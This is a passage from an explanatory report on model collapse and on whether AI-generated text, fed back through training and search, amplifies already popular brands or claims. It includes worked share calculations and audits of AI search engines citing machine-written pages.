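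Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that such experiments usually discard the original text, although it remains on the web. They proved that in linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line to data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's generated data replace all earlier data. If the new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times that of the first model. In their experiments with language models, keeping the original data also prevented the error from growing uncontrollably.

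This greatly weakens the prediction that training on web text must ruin future models. Developers still have their old text collections, and they can filter new ones and give some kinds of pages more weight. Dolezal and colleagues add that later stages of training mostly use purpose-made data rather than ordinary web pages. They also consider it an open question whether collapse persists when the generated text comes from many models rather than one.

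In 2025, Wright and colleagues measured variety in the output of existing models by comparing the factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. But newer models tended to produce a wider range than older ones, and retrieval usually widened it further. Training on a web with more machine-written text had therefore not steadily narrowed the models' output by then, though improvements in training could have hidden some loss.

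Most studies of collapse measure variety or prediction error, and neither shows whether popular items gain share. In the market with eighty small brands, variety falls sharply while the leader's expected share stays the same. A leader's share could also rise from 20% to 40% without any brand disappearing, if all eighty rivals keep a few mentions each. To detect such a gain, researchers would have to track the shares of particular brands or claims from one generation of models to the next.

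### A popular shoe over repeated rounds

Whether a popular item gains share depends on the amplification exponent g and on how much text from outside the loop enters each round. Suppose again that shoe A starts with 60% of the mentions, shoe B has 40%, and g is 2. If generated text replaces all the text in each round, A's share climbs towards 100%, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose that generated text makes up 30% of each round, while the other 70% is human-written text in which A keeps its original 60%. The share in the next round is

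next share = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × a² / (a² + b²),

where a and b are the current shares of A and B. A's share rises to 62.8% in the first round and 64.2% in the second, then settles near 65.5%. At that point, the human-written text pulls the share down as strongly as the generated text pushes it up. The table gives the share at which A settles for other mixtures.

| Generated share of each round | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
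|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| 30% | 58% | 60% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 55% | 60% | 86% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |

These calculations use invented numbers and are not forecasts. An exponent of 2 is also higher than most of the evidence from live engines suggests. The comparison of cited pages with answers in Chinese AI search engines implied an exponent of roughly 1.1 to 1.4. With an exponent of 1.2 and 30% generated text, A would settle at about 61%.

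The effect can be much larger when the leader faces many small rivals. If one brand has 20% of the mentions and eighty others have 1% each, an exponent of 2 and 30% generated text raise the leader's share to about 43%. The human-written text still keeps that share from reaching 100%.

Keeping the original data protects less against amplification than against random error. If nothing is deleted and each round adds a batch of generated text as large as the original collection, the human-written fraction of the total keeps shrinking. With an exponent of 2, nine generated batches raise A's share of the whole collection from 60% to about 84%, and the share keeps rising. The result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues is consistent with this, because their models make random errors but have no systematic tilt towards popular answers.

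Human-written text holds A's share down only if people don't copy the models. In the calculation, human writers always mention A 60% of the time. If they start choosing shoes from chatbots' lists, they will mention A more often, as the generated text does. New laboratory tests and experience with worn-out shoes would have the opposite effect, because they add evidence that did not come from a model.

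### Whether anyone has observed the whole loop

No published study seems to have tracked a brand or claim through the whole loop outside a simulation. The theoretical model of an AI trained on the beliefs it shapes assumes a closed loop, and the news-learning experiment used a simulated stream of reports. Graphite acknowledges that its simulations do not prove such a collapse is already happening in AI search.

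Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the four engines they audited cited 28 pages from factually.co that Pangram classified as AI-generated. The website describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so the engines were apparently using another AI system's output as a source. The audit did not examine where those pages got their claims or whether they changed the engines' answers, so it can't show that anything became more popular as a result.

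Generated text could influence answers quickly through search results. Engines repeated the invented hot-dog championship within a day, although a person wrote that page. Influence through training takes longer because it requires a new version of the model. By then, advertising, new products or a recall may also have changed a brand's popularity, which makes the effect of generated text hard to isolate.

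Pages based on a model's answer are also hard to identify. Graphite gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without further help. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, even though the model chose the films. The share of machine-written text on the web may therefore understate how much of the web repeats models' recommendations.
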